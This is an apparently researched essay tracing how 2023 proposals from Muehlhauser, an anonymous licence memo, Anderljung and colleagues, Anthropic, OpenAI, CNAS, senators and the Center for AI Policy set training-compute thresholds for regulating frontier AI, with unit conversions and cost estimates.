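In 2023 nobody had tested enough models to know how much training compute dangerous abilities required, but three documents from that spring and summer included figures for a threshold. Luke Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, suggested as much compute as a billion dollars could buy. An unsigned memo, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, used 10^27 "bit operations". Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example. Two of the three figures are ambiguous, so when all three are converted to the same unit, the highest could be anywhere from 3 to 250 times the lowest.

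### The price of an operation

Converting dollars into operations requires a price. Jack Clark of Anthropic, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out what it would cost to reach the executive order's main threshold of 10^26. He assumed that a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at a bulk price of $2 an hour. Each chip can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the training run uses 40% of that speed:

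- 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 operations per second
- 8 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour
- 10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours
- 34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gives $104 million. For the older A100, which he assumed would do 16-bit operations and cost $0.80 an hour, he got $119 million before multiplying by 1.5. That figure is based on the chips reaching 60% of their top speed, more than the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers usual.

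Clark wrote after the order, when compute was probably cheaper than in early 2023. Lohn and Musser had used a much higher price in 2022, about $450 per petaflop/s-day on Google's chips. At that price, a run of 10^26 operations, or about 1.16 million petaflop/s-days, would have cost $521 million. A buyer in the spring of 2023 would probably have paid a price between Clark's and theirs, so the conversions below use $104 million and $521 million as the low and high prices of 10^26 operations.

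### A billion dollars of compute

Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and sat on Anthropic's board, though he wrote that the opinions were his own. His list, published on 17 April 2023, began with controls on exporting "frontier AI models" to anyone. He defined these as models whose general capabilities exceed some threshold or, "more simply", that are trained with more than a set compute budget, for example "as much compute as $1 billion can buy today". Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on an economics blog, repeated the suggestion that month.

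At the low price, a billion dollars buys

10^26 × ($1,000 million ÷ $104 million) ≈ 9.6 × 10^26 operations

and at the high price about 1.9 × 10^26. The threshold would therefore have been roughly 9 to 46 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and no model of the time would have come close to it.

The word "today" fixes the threshold at April 2023 prices. If chips later fall to half the price, a developer would reach the threshold by spending $500 million. The phrase doesn't specify whether the billion dollars is for renting chips for a single run or buying them outright. The second reading would allow much more compute, because a company that bought its chips could use them for years.

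Muehlhauser also wanted developers of frontier models to obtain a licence, protect the models from theft and let an independent auditor test them. He gave no other definition of "frontier AI models" for these proposals, so he may have meant the billion-dollar example to apply to them too. For hardware, he suggested tracking chips above a capability threshold, such as the one in the US export controls of October 2022, and requiring a licence to gather large numbers of them, though he did not say how many.

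He wanted export controls to limit the spread of the models that probably posed the greatest risk. But US export rules generally don't apply to software that its owner has published without restrictions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Unless the government also changed the rules for published software, the controls wouldn't have stopped a company from putting a model it had spent a billion dollars on online for anyone to download, which is the easiest way for a model to spread.

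Muehlhauser wrote that none of the ideas were original to him, that none had received enough scrutiny, and that his post shouldn't convince anyone. He added that experts had begun to draft details for most of the ideas, but he did not name the experts or include their drafts.

### The licence memo

The licence memo gives no author or date. It cites an April 2023 study in which a language model ran a remote laboratory, so it was written that month at the earliest. It also calls a Commerce Department request for comments on AI accountability, published the same month, "recent". It describes LLaMA as Meta's most recent powerful AI, so it was probably written before Meta released Llama 2 in July.

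The author, or authors, proposed licences at three stages:

1. Anyone who gathers a "critical mass" of advanced chips, for example more than 1,000, would need a licence. They would have to keep the chips secure against cyberattacks, and report any large training run.
2. A developer would need a licence before a large training run, for example one of more than 10^27 bit operations. It would have to use methods that reduce the chance of the model designing biological weapons, generating classified information about nuclear weapons, or escaping like a computer worm.
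3. Once the model was finished, independent evaluators would check it before the developer could distribute it. The requirements would be lighter if users could only interact with the model through a website, because the developer could still fix it.

The author explained the figure of 10^27 briefly, as "just beyond the current frontier" and costing more than $10 million. In the main text, the same threshold determines which runs chip owners must report and which runs need a licence. In the appendix, chip owners must report runs from a lower threshold, for which the author gave no figure.

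For the third stage, the author considered using the size of the finished model as a simple trigger, and noted that a few dozen models had more than 100 billion parameters. A trigger at that size would have covered Gopher but not Chinchilla, which was smaller but performed better.

Muehlhauser's list and the memo both propose tracking advanced chips, licensing large collections of them and licensing the development of frontier models. Both justify the tracking by the worry that developers could otherwise evade the later rules with undeclared hardware. The memo may be one of the drafts that Muehlhauser mentioned, or the two may draw on the same discussions, but neither possibility identifies who wrote the memo. The Institute for Law & AI later used the memo's three headings, "AI Hardware", "AI Creation" and "AI Proliferation", but introduced the scheme with only the words "it has been suggested".

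### What existing law allowed

The memo recommended pursuing three legal routes at once. Congress could pass a new law with criminal penalties. The government could make its grants and contracts conditional on compliance, which would reach many developers indirectly because the large cloud companies have federal contracts. The government could also use existing statutes, above all 50 USC 4555, which lets the president obtain information from industry to support the national defence. According to the memo, officials could use this power to make companies report advanced chips, and perhaps training runs too, which would be "a novel, though credible, use of the authorities".

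Section 705 of the Korean War-era Defense Production Act (50 USC 4555) allows the president to gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". According to the Institute for Law & AI, the government had mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Requiring companies to report continuously on their training runs would be a considerable departure.

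Section 705 of the Defense Production Act supports a reporting requirement but not a licensing requirement. As a basis for licensing the training of models, the memo suggested the Atomic Energy Act, which might already make a model classified if it could produce secret data about nuclear weapons. The Institute ranked that Act among the less promising options. It noted that another part of the Defense Production Act could in theory support partial licensing, if the government allocated scarce chips to companies that met its conditions, but thought officials were unlikely to try this. A compute threshold could therefore trigger reports without new legislation, but a full licensing system would need Congress to act. The executive order later used the Defense Production Act to require reports.

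### How large is 10^27 bit operations?

The memo doesn't define a "bit operation". The term suggests that operations on longer numbers count for more, but there are at least two ways to weight them.

One possible source is the chip export rule of October 2022, which, as CNAS (2024) recounts, restricted sales of AI chips to China. The rule measured a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is

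312 × 16 = 4,992

which is just above the rule's cutoff of 4,800. The rule applied to chips that reached the cutoff and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from looking twice as powerful merely because it handles 8-bit numbers at twice the speed. Applied to a whole training run, the same method gives a total that depends mainly on how many chips the developer used and for how long, whichever number format it chose.

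The memo's author clearly had the export controls in mind, because the memo describes the chips to be tracked as the category that the United States was already keeping from China and Russia. If the author borrowed the rule's method, each 16-bit operation counts as 16 bit operations:

10^27 ÷ 16 = 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP

The other method comes from the way circuits multiply. To multiply two 16-bit numbers, a simple circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 one-bit steps. Researchers who study low-precision models often count bit operations in this way. The threshold is then

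10^27 ÷ 256 ≈ 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Both results assume 16-bit training, which was usual for large models at the time. With 8-bit training, they would be 1.25 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^25.

The memo contains three clues to the size of run its author had in mind:

| Clue in the memo | If the threshold is 6.25 × 10^25 | If the threshold is 3.9 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Just beyond the current frontier | 3 times the estimate for GPT-4 | Under a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, but 1.6 times Google's PaLM |
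| Costs more than $10 million | $65 million to $326 million | $4 million to $20 million |
| The best models need several thousand top chips for over a month | 4,000 H100s for about 15 months | 4,000 H100s for about 4 weeks |

The last row assumes that an H100 does 16-bit operations at half its 8-bit speed, and that the run uses 40% of it.

The cost and the number of chips fit the lower figure much better. Someone who expected a run to cost $65 million or more probably wouldn't describe it as costing over $10 million, though that would be true. The first clue depends on what the author knew about GPT-4. An author who relied on published figures would have counted PaLM, at about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, among the largest models and thought 3.9 × 10^24 was just beyond the frontier. An author who had seen Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which the Future of Life Institute printed in April 2023,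 would have known that 3.9 × 10^24 was well below the frontier.

The limit of 1,000 chips also fits the lower figure better. A thousand H100s could perform 3.9 × 10^24 operations in just under four months, but would need about five years for 6.25 × 10^25. If the hardware licence was meant to cover anyone who could complete a training run that required a licence in a reasonable time, a limit of 1,000 chips is sensible for the lower figure but needlessly strict for the higher one.

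The main reason to prefer the higher figure is the export rule, which was the best-known US regulation on AI chips and weighted operations by bit length only once. The author may also have multiplied correctly but used an old cost estimate, or rounded to a convenient power of ten. On balance, the memo's own numbers favour about 4 × 10^24, but not strongly enough to rule out 6 × 10^25.

OpenAI would have needed a licence to train GPT-4 at the lower figure but not at the higher one. Many other companies would also have needed one soon afterwards at the lower figure. The memo's author expected the rules to affect only a few chip owners and users. But Clark observed that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, about the cost of a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25, and predicted that the threshold would cover far more companies than legislators had expected.

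### The example of 10^26

Anderljung and colleagues marked 10^26 operations as only an example, both as a trigger ("for example") and as an exemption ("(say)").

In a footnote to the exemption, they wrote that 10^26 operations would cost "nearly or more than $100 million in compute alone", based on two public estimates of how many operations a dollar buys. That is up to about 10^18 operations per dollar, close to Clark's later price. At that rate, a university group that spends $1 million can perform 10^24 operations, or 1% of the exemption's limit.

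They did not explain why they chose 10^26 instead of, say, 3 × 10^25 or 10^27. One plausible reason is that it was the next power of ten above the estimates for GPT-4, and so the first round number that would exempt every existing model.

This may be the earliest proposal to use 10^26 operations as a regulatory threshold, but there are two reasons for doubt. The current text of the paper is the November revision, which isn't enough to show that the figure was there in July, before the executive order. The memo's threshold is also close to 10^26 if its author weighted operations by 16, and closer still for 8-bit training. Shavit's March 2023 figure of 10^25 was an illustration, not a proposal.

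The paper's acknowledgements thank Muehlhauser for feedback, so at least one of its authors was in touch with him. That makes it more likely that they shared ideas about thresholds, but it doesn't show that anyone took the number 10^26 from him or from the memo.

### The figures side by side

The costs in the last column use the low and high prices above, except for the chip licence, which uses Clark's $2 an hour.

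| Proposal | Date | Figure | What it would trigger | Stated reason | In FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | 17 April 2023 | Compute worth $1 billion | Export controls on the model | Simpler than measuring capability | 1.9 × 10^26 to 9.6 × 10^26 | $1 billion |
| Licence memo, training | Undated, April 2023 at the earliest | 10^27 bit operations | A licence to train | Just beyond the current frontier | 3.9 × 10^24 or 6.25 × 10^25 | $4–20 million or $65–326 million; over $10 million in the memo |
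| Licence memo, hardware | The same | 1,000 chips | A licence to gather the chips | Powerful models need thousands of chips | About 1.3 × 10^25 per year on H100s | About $18 million per year |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023, revised in November | 10^26 FLOP | Regulation above it, or an exemption below it | Simple, known before training, spares small developers | 10^26 | $104–521 million; "nearly or more than $100 million" in the paper |

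### Cost and size instead of danger

None of these authors derived a number from evidence of danger. That would have required testing models trained with increasing amounts of compute. If, for instance, novices began to succeed at making a nerve agent with help from models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, a regulator could have set the threshold somewhat below that level. Such tests barely existed. The memo's author considered the methods of the time useful but insufficient, and wanted government experts on biological, nuclear and cyber weapons to help with them.

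The authors had reasons to think that larger models were generally more dangerous. Those reasons support a compute threshold, but they support 10^25 and 10^27 equally well. The memo's author used the size of existing models and the cost of a training run to choose a number. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned only the cost. Muehlhauser gave no reason for choosing a billion dollars.

The memo's author disagreed with Anderljung and colleagues about whether existing models were dangerous. According to the memo, recently released models could already create new malware quickly and automate the synthesis of chemical weapons. If so, a threshold above all existing models would exempt some dangerous ones. The author accepted this for models that had already spread, writing that "the threats of today are already lost". Anderljung and colleagues could exempt existing models because they thought them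 safe enough. Both arguments lead to a threshold just above the largest existing model, so a threshold there is little evidence of how dangerous its proposer thought those models were.

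## What companies and think tanks told federal agencies in 2023

In the spring of 2023 two US agencies asked the public how to govern AI. One reply, Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), dated 6 June, suggests that developers should register training runs that reach 10^26 operations. Anthropic proposed this figure publicly before *Frontier AI Regulation*, which came out the following month.

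### What the agencies asked

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on information policy, published its request in the Federal Register (2023) on 13 April. It asked how audits, assessments and certifications could show that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. Its 34 questions covered almost any automated system that affects people's rights or opportunities, from hiring software to chatbots, but none mentioned computing power. In Question 17, the NTIA asked how to match the measures to the risk and who should calculate that risk, which gave respondents their best opening to propose a test for which models to cover.

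The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was preparing a national AI strategy, followed with *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on 26 May. OSTP asked 29 questions on topics from greenhouse gases to jobs, including whether the government should oversee AI through registration, certification or licensing. These questions don't mention compute either, although the introduction notes that the United States had banned exports to China of high-end chips used to build AI. Respondents who proposed a compute threshold did so on their own initiative, and they had little room to justify one within OSTP's ten-page limit.

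### Anthropic's temporary figure

Anthropic named 10^26 operations in two of its answers to the NTIA. Asked how accountability should fit the life of an AI system, it wanted reviews during training, directly afterwards and again before release, and offered runs of at least 10^26 operations as a "rough proxy" for the models that needed them. In reply to a question about what records developers should keep, it proposed that they register large training runs with their home country's government before starting, and called 10^26 or higher "a plausible bar for now". The summary at the front of the comment refers only to "large AI training runs" and does not give the number.

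A developer would tell the government the model's type and size, the total compute, the expected completion date and the names of the responsible team members. It would also submit a safety plan with a risk assessment and explain how it would monitor the run and halt it if necessary. The register would be confidential.

In one answer in its comment, Anthropic argued against compute thresholds. It wrote that they change rapidly as the field advances, and that rules based mainly on compute or dataset size would probably cover too much or too little. It preferred tests of what models can do, for example whether a model can change the beliefs of a varied sample of people, or upload itself to the internet and earn money. Elsewhere in the comment, Anthropic wrote that a developer can add or remove a classifier, a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs, and get dramatically different test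 results. This requires no retraining, so a count of training operations would miss the change.

These positions are compatible because good tests did not yet exist. Anthropic mentioned that a benchmark for social bias alone took seven doctoral students and a professor six months to build. It also complained that many people outside AI companies assumed precise tests already existed for whatever policymakers cared about. Compute was therefore a stopgap, which Anthropic expected better tests to replace. Heim and Koessler later made a similar proposal to use compute as a first filter, but they expected regulators to keep using it alongside capability tests.

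Anthropic did not explain why it chose 10^26. It had no government figure to copy, since the first "living example" of a compute threshold was the executive order of October 2023, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of 10^26 operations, so the register would probably have been empty at first.

### OpenAI's comparison with models shown to be safe

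OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, submitted on 12 June 2023, supports registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable foundation models. Altman had recommended licensing to the Senate in May, though the NTIA had not asked about it. OpenAI wrote that its way of building models needed a "unique scale of computing resources" and called this a "promising basis" for placing extra duties on companies like itself, but it gave no compute figure.

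OpenAI suggested that developers might need a licence to create models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". Anderljung and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, described the same comparison in their appendix a month later. OpenAI did not explain how to make the comparison, but acknowledged that many questions about the design of a licensing system remained open.

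It also suggested licensing the companies that provide the computing power. A cloud company might then have to refuse a very large job from an unlicensed developer, which would give the government a second way to enforce the rule.

### Bit operations with a definition

Three researchers at CNAS, giving their personal views, proposed the most detailed compute threshold. In *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) recommended that Congress create a regulator with the power to license frontier AI. They wrote that the simplest system to create and enforce would require a licence for any training run above a set amount of compute. In a note, they suggested that, as of June 2023, a threshold of about 10^27 bit operations would capture the next generation of models. They estimated that such a run would cost around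 $100 million, which only a handful of developers could afford.

The undated licence memo used the same figure but did not define a bit operation. Fist and colleagues used the definition from the US chip export controls, which multiplies the number of operations by their bit length. Their threshold is therefore 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP for 16-bit training, which is below Anthropic's figure, and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP for 8-bit training, which is above it.

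This makes it more likely that the memo also uses the export-control definition, which would put its threshold at 6.25 × 10^25 rather than 3.9 × 10^24. Both documents give the same number in the same unusual unit, and both set the threshold just beyond the models of the time. The costs still don't match well, because the memo says "more than $10 million", a tenth of the CNAS figure. The two documents probably have a common source, but that doesn't show who wrote the memo.

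The unit also affects which training runs need a licence. For example, a company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 operations would need a licence under the CNAS proposal if it trained in 16-bit format (1.28 × 10^27 bit operations), but not if it trained in 8-bit format (6.4 × 10^26). Under Anthropic's proposal, it would not have to register the run in either case.

Fist and colleagues also wanted to use the threshold to find the data centres where developers could train such models. Officials would look for sites able to perform the threshold number of operations within a set time or budget. If the limit were 90 days, for example, a site would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips to complete 6.25 × 10^25 operations, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 per second. Those data centres would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and check the identity of customers who use large amounts of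 compute. The CNAS researchers expected the identity checks to affect far less than 1% of cloud users.

They thought the threshold could slowly rise as AI and safety measures improved, so that it would not hold back smaller companies. But they warned that better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They asked the government to keep it flexible, without saying which consideration should prevail.

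### Reporting and licensing

The table shows how each respondent would identify the models to cover, and what would follow.

| Respondent | Compute | Capability | Comparison with other models | Number | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to the NTIA | Temporary test | Preferred test | New review if a model's abilities change greatly | 10^26 FLOP | Register the run, then undergo reviews |
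| OpenAI, to the NTIA | "Promising basis" for extra duties | Highly capable models that may be dangerous | More capable than models shown to be safe | None | Registration and licences |
| Fist and colleagues, to OSTP | Simplest trigger for a licence | Meaningful chance of severe harm | At the frontier of capabilities | 10^27 bit operations | Licence to release a model, and ideally to train it |

Anthropic firmly recommended registration, which would bring models to the government's attention based on their training compute but would not require its permission. It mentioned safety checks on large new runs only as something the government "could also explore". But it did want to stop the release of some finished models. Once researchers had worked out a risk threshold based on capability, a developer whose model exceeded it without adequate safeguards would have to halt deployment and notify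 regulators.

Fist and colleagues went further because they doubted that a licence for release would be enough. Thieves or insiders might copy a model as soon as training ended. It is also hard to say when deployment begins, since developers often let outside workers use a model during the last stages of training.

OpenAI supported licensing in principle but was cautious about the details. It wrote that developers "could be required" to hold a licence and that it "could be appropriate to consider" registering training runs.

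Even a register carries risks, because competitors and foreign spies would be interested in a list of the leading companies' next large models and when each should be ready. Anthropic warned that disclosing details of training runs could intensify the race between developers or between hostile states, and asked for legal protection against theft and public disclosure.

Anthropic has since proposed a stronger role for government. Its new framework would let governments block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The framework covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 2023 figure, by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

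### How common the idea was

All three respondents thought compute could help identify the models that needed extra rules. Two gave a number, and only Anthropic named 10^26. But NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written comments on its request alone, and these three organisations were far from typical. They focused on the most advanced models, and two of them were building them.

Other respondents had different priorities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called for risk-based rules that fill gaps in existing law (*NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23*, 2023). Such rules neither require nor exclude a special category for large models. The consumer group Public Knowledge wanted accountability measures to be enforceable and under democratic control (Garcia, *Comments of Public Knowledge*, 2023). Search Engine Journal reported that Microsoft, which had published a blueprint called *Governing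 AI* in May, also wrote to the NTIA.

Only a minority of the comments probably proposed compute thresholds, because neither agency had asked about compute and most of the NTIA's questions were about audits of AI systems in general. Confirming this would require searching both complete sets of comments.

The 10^26 figure reached the government well before the October order, in Anthropic's answer to the NTIA. OSTP said that it would also draw on the comments sent to the NTIA, so a White House office had promised to consider that answer. Officials could have taken the figure from it, but the filing doesn't show that anyone did.

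The people behind the 2023 proposals did not work separately either. Fist co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, and his response to OSTP cites it as forthcoming. Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board, had commented on that paper. The similar figures may therefore reflect conversations within a small group, and are weak evidence that several experts arrived at about 10^26 independently.

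## What members of Congress proposed in 2023

Only Congress could create a full licensing system for AI models. Senators put forward at least four AI proposals in 2023, and none of the four set a compute threshold. In April 2024, four senators proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations, a figure they took from the executive order.

| Text | What it covered | Main duty | Compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
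| SAFE Innovation framework, June 2023 | AI in general | None, only principles | None |
| Graham–Warren bill, July 2023 | Dominant digital platforms | A licence for the platform | None |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models, and models for high-risk uses | Registration and a licence | None |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill, November 2023 | AI systems with important uses | Risk assessments and reports | None |
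| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 | General-purpose models, and models for four dangerous fields, above a compute threshold | Notice before training, a licence before release | 10^26 |

### A licence for models like GPT-4

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman recommend licensing in May. In early September they released a framework for a law, which Blumenthal called a "legislative blueprint". He hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

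In the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of policy documents, senators proposed an independent oversight body to run a licensing system. Companies would have to register with it if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before deployment, look after its data properly and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to reduce the risk of regulatory capture.

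This scope combined two approaches that others treated as alternatives. A small facial-recognition program would need a licence because of its use, while GPT-4 would need one because of its general abilities, however customers used it.

The senators did not define "sophisticated", and they gave only one example, GPT-4, so it is unclear whether most other models would require a licence. Suppose a company had trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that takes 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The company probably wouldn't need a licence if "sophisticated" means roughly as capable as GPT-4, but it would, along with many others, if the word covers any large language model that people can use for many tasks. CSET likewise wrote in its comments on the framework that licensing AI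 firms would first require definitions of the key elements.

The senators went further than the White House commitments of July and the proposals for a threshold of 10^26 operations by giving GPT-4 as an example, since all of those left that model out. A regulator would have had to set a compute threshold of about 2 × 10^25 operations or less to cover GPT-4.

The framework is also unclear about when companies would need a licence. It mentions testing before deployment but not training runs, which suggests that they would need one to release a model. Yet the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, took it to mean that they would need one to develop a model. If companies need a licence only before release, the oversight body gets no chance to stop a dangerous training run. Stopping such runs was the purpose of the second stage in the anonymous licence memo.

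Other parts of the framework did not depend on a model's size or abilities. People would be able to sue AI companies for violating their privacy or civil rights, though the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* warned that this could produce a spate of lawsuits. Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, would not apply to AI. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and companies would have to label deepfakes. The senators also wanted export controls on "advanced" models, again without defining the term.

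Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) announced a 12 September hearing on the framework, with witnesses from Microsoft, Nvidia and Boston University's law school. One of the witnesses, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the framework as a strong step towards effective regulation.

### Uses, platforms and principles

Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on 15 November that sorted AI systems by use, with categories for "high-impact" and "critical-impact" systems. Companies that deployed critical-impact AI would have to assess the risks and send transparency reports to the Commerce Department, according to Akin Gump's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation and Accountability Act* (2023). Inside Global Tech's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Introduce New AI Transparency Legislation* (2023) described it as one of the first bills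 with specific text for regulating the testing and use of AI across industries.

Under such a scheme, a developer could train a model with 10^27 operations without triggering the critical-impact duties, which would begin when somebody deployed it for a critical purpose. The Future of Life Institute objected to this gap and asked the sponsors to add advanced general-purpose systems to the critical-impact category. It also asked them to let the Commerce Secretary keep a system off the market if it posed an unacceptable risk. The version of the bill printed after committee approval has a section on standards for detecting "emergent and anomalous behavior", but it creates no special class of large models because of such behavior.

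In July 2023, Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a commission that would license dominant digital platforms. The requirement depended on a company's position in the market, so a start-up that did not run a dominant platform could have trained the most powerful model in the world without a licence. The bill shows that senators from both parties could support federal licensing of technology companies, though for reasons that had little to do with frontier models.

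In June, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, released his SAFE Innovation framework, which set out principles for later laws, including security, accountability and explainability. He had not yet addressed which models to regulate. He then invited experts and executives to a series of meetings called AI Insight Forums. The first took place behind closed doors on 13 September, the day after the Blumenthal–Hawley hearing, according to Kramer Levin's *US Senate Holds Hearing on Bipartisan AI Framework*.

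### The Center for AI Policy's four tests

Shortly before Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework, the Center for AI Policy (2023) launched with a proposal for a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license frontier AI development. It also proposed strict liability for severe harm, meaning victims would not have to prove negligence. The group described its aim as "shippable policy", so it needed a definition that could go into a bill.

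Readers of its launch announcement on the forum LessWrong discussed four tests, any one of which would make a model "frontier AI". None set a threshold in operations, and two readers suggested adding one, so the first draft probably had no compute threshold. The table converts the tests into operations as far as possible, assuming six operations per parameter per token. For the cost test, it uses prices from Clark and from Lohn and Musser.

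| Test | Training compute for a model at the limit |
|---|---|
| More than 1 trillion training tokens | About 4.2 × 10^22 if it has 7 billion parameters |
| About 70–80 billion parameters | 5.9 × 10^23 to 7.7 × 10^23, at 20 tokens per parameter |
| 70% on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | No fixed amount |
| More than $10 million in training costs | 1.9 × 10^24 to 9.6 × 10^24 |

The proposal covered any model that met at least one of its tests, so the least demanding test determined how many models were covered. For small models, that was the token test, which a model with 7 billion parameters could meet using less than a seventh of GPT-3's training compute. Critics pointed out that this test covered nearly all the popular open models, including most versions of Meta's Llama as well as Falcon, Qwen and StarCoder. One critic searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, a website where developers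 share models, and found 3,276 entries. On his reading of the proposal, the government would have to review every one.

The exam test drew similar complaints. Critics said that 70% was about the score of GPT-3.5, that GPT-3.5 was very far from catastrophic, and that dozens of adapted versions of Llama 2 already scored higher. A member of the Center's staff replied that the original Llama 2 scored 68.9%, and that the group had set the limit just above it. There was little point in regulating a weaker model, since anyone who wanted one could use Llama 2. This is a reasonable argument for exempting models below 70%, but it doesn't show that models above 70% are dangerous. The staff member conceded that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but said the group needed "a concrete legal definition".

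The Center had also claimed that its plan would affect only a few companies. After the criticism, it added "people working with their models" and defended the rest of the claim by noting that most AI development involves smaller systems, such as image classifiers and weather models. A critic replied that about 2,000 of the 15,000 AI preprints posted that year in one large online category concerned language models. By that measure, the Center was right about most AI research, but 13% of the field is many more people than its reference to a few companies suggested.

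The Center dropped the token test during the same discussion. It also promised to exempt existing open models and to fast-track approval of clearly harmless models. Later it planned to introduce tiers, so that developers in the lower tiers would only have to report.

### How much to trust the regulator

The fast track was central to the Center's defence of a broad definition. The Center's executive director, Thomas Larsen, explained the reasoning in a personal essay, *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (Larsen, 2023). He would have preferred a capability test but shared the common doubts about predicting and measuring capabilities. He therefore suggested combining several imperfect measures, including compute, parameters, cost and forecasts of capability. The agency could change these measures as the field advanced, without waiting for Congress.

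Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the essay, thought the disagreement was mostly about how good the regulator would be. A competent agency could approve safe models quickly, so a broad definition would do little harm. A critic who writes as 1a3orn had written that an incompetent agency with thousands of applications might examine each one and become so unpopular that politicians abolished it, or might approve nearly all of them without reviewing them.

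This makes the definition more important than Larsen's essay suggests. A broad definition relies on the agency to correct the law's mistakes case by case, so a bad regulator can do more damage to harmless projects than it could under a narrow one. Stein-Perlman asked Larsen for an example of where the line might fall, such as a ban on language models and biological models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, because readers couldn't judge a proposal that left so much to the agency.

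### The suggestion of effective compute

One reader of the Center's announcement proposed replacing the $10 million test with a threshold on effective compute, because better chips and algorithms make training cheaper every year. If a dollar bought twice as much effective compute each year, spending just under $10 million would buy 32 times as much after five years. A fixed cost limit would exempt increasingly powerful models. An effective-compute limit would avoid this problem, but Heim and Koessler later argued that regulators would have trouble applying it before training.

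Another reader showed that fixing this problem makes the first complaint worse. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 operations with the methods used for GPT-4, and algorithms then improve twofold every year. After ten years they are 1,024 times better, so about 10^24 actual operations are enough. To stay below the danger point, the threshold would have to fall too, and by then it would cover many developers. The reader thought this was basically unavoidable and that the Center should openly admit it.

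By October the Center for AI Policy had adopted part of this view. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), published six days before the executive order, it argued that a bill based on the framework "must include specific criteria" for the systems that need a licence. It wanted thresholds to adapt as algorithms improve, and mentioned Anthropic's use of effective compute as one possible approach. It also followed RAND, a research organisation, in recommending that the oversight body track advanced chips.

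The Center's later drafts show how unsettled the right figure was. Its full model bill, released in April 2024, would initially place a system in the "medium-concern" tier if the final training run used at least 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the executive order's main threshold (Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024)). At Clark's price, such a run would have cost about $1 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, thought the figure should have been higher. A year after releasing the bill, the Center proposed exempting any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training, a hundred times its original 2023 cost limit. The FRONTIER Act, a more recent bill in Congress, also uses $1 billion, but applies it to a company's total spending on development, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

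### Why senators named a model and advocates named numbers

Blumenthal and Hawley knew that a compute threshold was an option, because Altman had told their subcommittee in May that it would be the easiest kind. They probably left it out because their document was meant to get other senators to agree on a licensing system in principle before anyone wrote the bill, though none of the sources gives a reason. Most of their colleagues had heard of GPT-4, but far fewer would have had an opinion on 10^25 operations. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so the senators could name the model but would have had to guess the number.

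An example is also harder to criticize than a specific test. Once the Center had published its tests, critics could compare them with lists of existing models, and they found the problem with the token test almost immediately. They could not check the word "sophisticated" this way. The senators therefore avoided an argument about Llama 2, but developers of models like Llama 2 could not tell whether the framework applied to them.

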